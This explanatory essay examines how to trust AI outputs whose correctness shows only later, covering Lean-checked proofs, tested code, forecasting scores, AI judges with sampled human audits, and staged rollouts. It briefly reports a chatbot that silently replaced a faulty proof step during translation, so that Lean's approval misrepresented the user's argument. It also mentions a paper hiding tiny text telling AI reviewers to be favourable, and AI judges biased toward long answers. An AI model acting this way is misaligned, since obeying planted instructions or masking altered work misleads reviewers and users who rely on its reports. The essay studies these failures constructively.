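OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae credits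 outside experts.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as one would expect. This is very weak evidence that the Lean proofs made a difference, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake. If 58% of the results had no Lean proof, a random mistake would have had a 58% chance of falling among them. The reason to trust the checked results is how the checking works, and one day's error count adds almost no further support.

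The same count gives little reason to trust the unchecked results. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, a crude estimate because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take a long time to accept the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most will turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

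Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This matters for the unchecked results because the model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If it correctly solved 370 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for only 2% of the other 3,630, about 73 of its 443 apparent successes, or one in six, would be false. Readers can't estimate this share without knowing what happened to the failures. A Lean check would remove all 73, provided that each formal theorem matched the intended one.

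Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. The company came closer to this with an earlier, much smaller set of results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

### Proving the wrong thing

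A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the user intended. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a sorting program works, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a correct proof that it does would pass the computer's check. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

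Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a more serious case of this kind. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a piece of rigorous mathematics, and presented it as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The article says a committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page proof private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct.

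The committee later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The blog's next post on the subject, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, adds that the committee's assessments of this part mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, the announcement is misleading even if the proof and the assessments contain no errors. Judging whether the critic is right requires someone who understands the problem, but that person doesn't have to wait for consequences to appear.

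Lean can accept the formal version of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Because the chatbot had replaced the faulty step, Lean's approval was no evidence that the user's argument was sound.

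The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced in September that solutions can break down in a finite time, and published a paper and Lean code. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it establishes a weaker claim. For another bound, the paper and the code give different results, with different arguments.

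Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code contains a solution, mathematicians can accept the theorem now, but they should not yet rely on the paper's intermediate steps. Mathematicians often build on such steps, as did the two manuscripts that failed along with the third.

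Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem computers are known to be able to solve. People can still check a particular translation line by line.

### Code that passes its tests

Few people write a formal proof for ordinary software. They run it on examples, which shows only that it works on those examples. Suppose an AI writes a program that sets a membership's renewal date by adding one to the year of the joining date. It passes 200 tests with dates from 2026 and 2027. Then someone joins on 29 February 2028, and the program sets the renewal for 29 February 2029, a date that does not exist. The program had this fault from the start, but no joining date in 2026 or 2027 could reveal it.

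Passing a test is evidence that a program works, just as a year without a leak is evidence that a boiler is sound. If 20% of AI-written programs have a fault, and the tests would reveal 80% of the faults, a program that passes still has a 4.8% chance of being faulty. But the 80% is an average over all kinds of fault. These tests would reveal no faults that depend on a leap day, so passing them leaves the chance of such a fault almost unchanged.

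The programmer could have caught this bug by trying all 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle. Most programs accept too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and some bugs depend on conditions outside the program, such as how many people use it at once. Tests also can't show that code will be hard to change next year. If the AI wrote both the program and the tests, it may have overlooked leap days in both.

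### When past accuracy carries over

When nobody can check an output directly, people often ask how accurate the system has been. Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 questions about renting a home, 900 about deposits and 100 about eviction, and lawyers later found 950 of the answers correct. That 95% accuracy mostly reflects how the chatbot did on deposit questions.

| | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
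|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Eviction | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A tenant who faces eviction should use the 68% accuracy figure for eviction questions, though with only 100 cases the true figure could be from about 58% to 77%. If eviction questions rise to half of the total next month, overall accuracy will probably fall to 83%, even though the chatbot has not changed. Past accuracy can help estimate accuracy on a new mix of cases, as long as someone recorded it for each kind of case and the new cases of each kind resemble the old ones. A change in eviction law could immediately make the 68% figure useless.

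A track record also requires that the cases with known outcomes represent the rest, which is rarely true when outcomes are delayed.

### Forecasts before they resolve

AI forecasters assign probabilities to future events, and researchers usually grade them with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

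Suppose two forecasters predict whether each of 100 companies will go bankrupt within five years. Twenty do, five of them in the first year. At the end of that year, only those five outcomes are known, because the surviving companies could still fail later.

| | Score after one year (5 questions) | Final score (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every company a 90% chance of bankruptcy | 0.01 | 0.65 |
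| Gives every company a 20% chance of bankruptcy | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The worse forecaster looks almost perfect for the first year because only resolved cases are counted. Researchers can avoid this bias by using questions that resolve on a fixed date, whatever the outcome.

Accuracy on questions that resolve soon may be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones, because over short periods a forecaster can do well by expecting things to stay as they are. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster puts it at 0.5%. On questions about the next month, the mistake raises the forecaster's average Brier score by 0.000025, which no realistic test could detect. Over five years, the true chance is 45% and the forecaster's estimate is 26%, which raises the score by about 0.037, some 1,500 times as much.

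Researchers can test an AI's forecasting without waiting by asking it to predict events that have already happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that such tests are hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak in many ways. The model may have read about the event during training, or a search tool may return an article that someone updated afterwards. The choice of question can also leak the answer. If a researcher in 2026 uses only questions with known answers, and one of them asks whether something will happen by 2040, the answer has to be yes. Paleka and colleagues also doubt that good results on such tests would carry over to real forecasting.

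Another approach is to check forecasts for contradictions before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that puts the chance of a Democratic victory in a presidential election at 60%, and that of a Republican victory also at 60%. If the AI bet at those odds, a trader could sell it two tickets for $0.60 each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans do. The AI would pay $1.20 and get back at most $1, so it would lose at least $0.20 whoever won. The paper uses the size of this guaranteed loss to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are.

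They compared these measures with Brier scores on questions that had resolved, and found that the more consistent AI forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This correlation makes consistency a useful early warning, but it is still a surrogate for accuracy. A forecaster could imagine one future in detail, then assign 100% to every event that happens in it and 0% to every other event. Its forecasts would never contradict one another, but they could be wrong about nearly everything. A developer could also train a model to avoid contradictions without teaching it anything about the world. Contradictions are therefore a stronger reason to reject a forecast than consistency is to accept one. The researchers also released a set of questions that resolve in 2028, which will provide a slower but more direct test.

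### Results for a model that is no longer in use

By 2028, developers will have replaced the models that first answered those questions. The same happens whenever outcomes take longer to observe than new models take to arrive. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to recommend treatments, needs a year to see how patients fare, and gets a new model every four months. By the time the results for January's model are complete, the hospital has used the May and September models and is installing the next one. However carefully it collects outcome data, the data will always be about three models old.

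*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial on a public safety question: whether AI chat models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind used to construct viruses. From June to August 2025, 153 people attempted a series of tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

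With so few successes, the comparison could only have detected a very large effect. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

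The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last participant finished, which is quick for a trial of this kind. Even so, users were already replacing the tested models with newer ones. The results therefore can't show what beginners could do with the models of late 2026, and a larger trial with the old models would narrow the interval but wouldn't show this either.

Old results are still useful. A developer can test every new model on the same early measurements, and use the old models to learn how those measurements relate to later outcomes, as the surrogate index does. This works only if the relation is the same for the new model. Estimates of the delay distribution probably stay accurate for longer than estimates of the error rate. If a wrong treatment takes eight months to show in a patient, it will take about as long whichever model recommended it, so the hospital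 at least knows roughly how long it would have to wait.

### Audits that come back late

Experts can check some of a system's outputs while the outcomes are pending. Expert review is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly have another AI score every output and send only a sample to people. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a company can use this arrangement to choose the best of several chatbots. Its illustrative costs are $0.01 for an AI score and $0.20 for a human audit.

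An AI judge's scores alone are not enough to justify trust, because the judge may favour some chatbots over others. Suppose one chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly and another 70%, but the second writes longer answers and the judge gives higher scores to long answers. The judge could then score them at 78% and 85%, and collecting a million more scores would only make the company more certain of the wrong choice. Some people also try to influence AI judges directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper that told AI reviewers to be favourable, in tiny letters hidden in a figure and coloured to match the graph. An AI's suspicion is not conclusive either. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked ChatGPT about one of the prominent results in the October release, and it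 called the result "a serious hallucination". An expert needs to check that verdict as much as the proof.

Human audits can correct the judge's scores, but the company must account for how it chose which answers to audit. Suppose a judge approves 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers and marks the other 100 as doubtful. Of these, 810 approved answers and 40 doubtful ones are correct, so the true accuracy is 85%. The company sends auditors a random half of the doubtful answers and a random tenth of the approved ones.

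| | Audited | Correct | Each audit stands for | Estimated number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the judge | 90 | 81 | 10 answers | 810 |
| Doubtful | 50 | 20 | 2 answers | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 101 | | 850 |

The judge's approvals suggest an accuracy of 90%. A simple average of the audits gives 101 out of 140, or 72%, because the company sent the auditors so many doubtful answers. Weighting each audit by the number of answers it stands for gives the correct 85%. (Real samples would vary by chance around these numbers.)

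Ao and colleagues use a formula that does the same thing and keeps the judge's scores as a starting point. For each answer, let F be the judge's score, Y the auditor's, π the probability with which the company chose to audit it, and A equal to 1 if it did and 0 if not. The answer then contributes

F + (A/π) × (Y − F)

The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate even if the judge is badly biased, because the audits are used to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. The company has to know the probability π that each answer is audited, and π must never be zero. If it audited only the answers the judge doubted, it could not discover that one in ten of the answers the judge approved was wrong.

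In simulations, auditing more of the cases where the judge was least reliable cut total costs by about half compared with auditing at a uniform rate. On real customer support requests, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%. By the rule of three, 40 successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. In the study's November version, Ao and colleagues consider audits that produce a correct answer to a customer's request. Using that answer to score every chatbot on the same request saves more money.

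Suppose auditors confirm a correct answer within a day but take two weeks to document a wrong one. After the first day, all 101 returned audits are favourable, and the company would conclude that the chatbot is never wrong. The returned audits are not a fair sample, even though the audits sent out were.

The company can avoid this by waiting until all the audits it requested up to some date are back, and estimating accuracy only from those audits. This works even if wrong answers take longer to audit, as long as there is a maximum delay and the company knows it. If there is no maximum, because some auditors never return the hardest cases, the company has to assume that the missing verdicts resemble those it received for similar answers. It can test this assumption by following up on a random sample of the missing audits until it has every verdict in the sample.

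Ao and colleagues prove that their method can keep the company's chance of choosing the wrong chatbot below the limit the company set, even when audits are late and no matter when the company checks the results. Late audits cost no more than prompt ones, and they postpone the decision by at most the longest delay.

The guarantee concerns the auditors' verdicts, which the method treats as correct. An auditor can look up whether a product has the feature the chatbot claimed. But an auditor who reads a plan for a career change has to predict how it will turn out, just as the customer does, and may make the same mistakes. Hindsight feedback would be better for advice like this if it were available in time.

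### Widening use in stages

A developer can also let a few people use a system first and admit more only when enough of the early outcomes are known. Suppose a company has an AI tax adviser that could have 100,000 users. Its worst likely mistake is advice that leads to a fine, and fines take time to arrive. From older cases, the company knows that 10% of fines arrive within one month of the advice, 50% within three months and 90% within six. The company would accept an adviser that gets 0.5% of users fined, but not 3%.

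The company starts with 400 users on the same day and plans to wait six months, but will withdraw the adviser as soon as the sixth fine arrives. With an acceptable adviser, it should expect 400 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.8 fines over the six months, with about a 1% chance of six or more. The dangerous adviser would produce 10.8 fines on average, with about a 4% chance of fewer than six.

| Time the company waits | Share of fines that have arrived | Fines expected from the dangerous adviser | Chance that it passes |
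|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10% | 1.2 | over 99% |
| Three months | 50% | 6 | 45% |
| Six months | 90% | 10.8 | 4% |

If a company kept the limit of six fines but admitted everyone after a month, the dangerous adviser would almost always pass the test. Starting with more users would help, but would also expose more people before anyone knew the result.

Unlike investigators who compare two treatments, the company can check its count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm. The number of fines never falls, so if the company stops because the count has reached six, it would also have found six or more at the end of the six months.

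If the adviser is dangerous, the sixth fine will typically arrive after about three months. Another six or so will follow, because withdrawing the adviser does not undo advice that people have already acted on. In total, about 12 of the 400 users are fined, compared with 3,000 if the company had released it to everyone. If the adviser is good, most of the 100,000 wait six months or longer for it because of the test.

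An adviser that passes could next go to 4,000 new users for another six months. With ten times as many users, the company can use a stricter standard. A limit of 27 fines would stop about 95% of advisers that get 1% of users fined, but only about 3% of those that get 0.5% fined.

Both stages would miss some harms. If the adviser ruins one user in 10,000, there is about a 4% chance that it ruins anyone among the first 400 users, and a 33% chance among the next 4,000. If the tax office reopens some returns after five years, F is zero for those cases throughout the trial, and adding more users would not make up for it. The company will also miss fines that users don't report and harm to people who are not users, such as an employee whose employer follows bad advice.

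Early users may differ from later ones. People who volunteer for a trial are probably more careful than average, and few of them will be looking for ways to commit fraud with the adviser's help. Other harms depend on scale. If 400 people use an obscure tax exemption, the government may not notice, but if 100,000 do, it may abolish the exemption and demand the money back. Limiting the number of users also gives little protection when a single misuse could be catastrophic, because the person responsible could be among the first 400.

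Replacing the model also complicates a staged release. If the company installs a new model every four months, no model will complete a six-month stage. The company could keep the first model running for the trial users and delay the new one, or restart the six months with each major change. If it counts the old model's time toward the new model's stage, it assumes that the new model makes no new kinds of mistake, and the fines that could test this assumption have not arrived yet.
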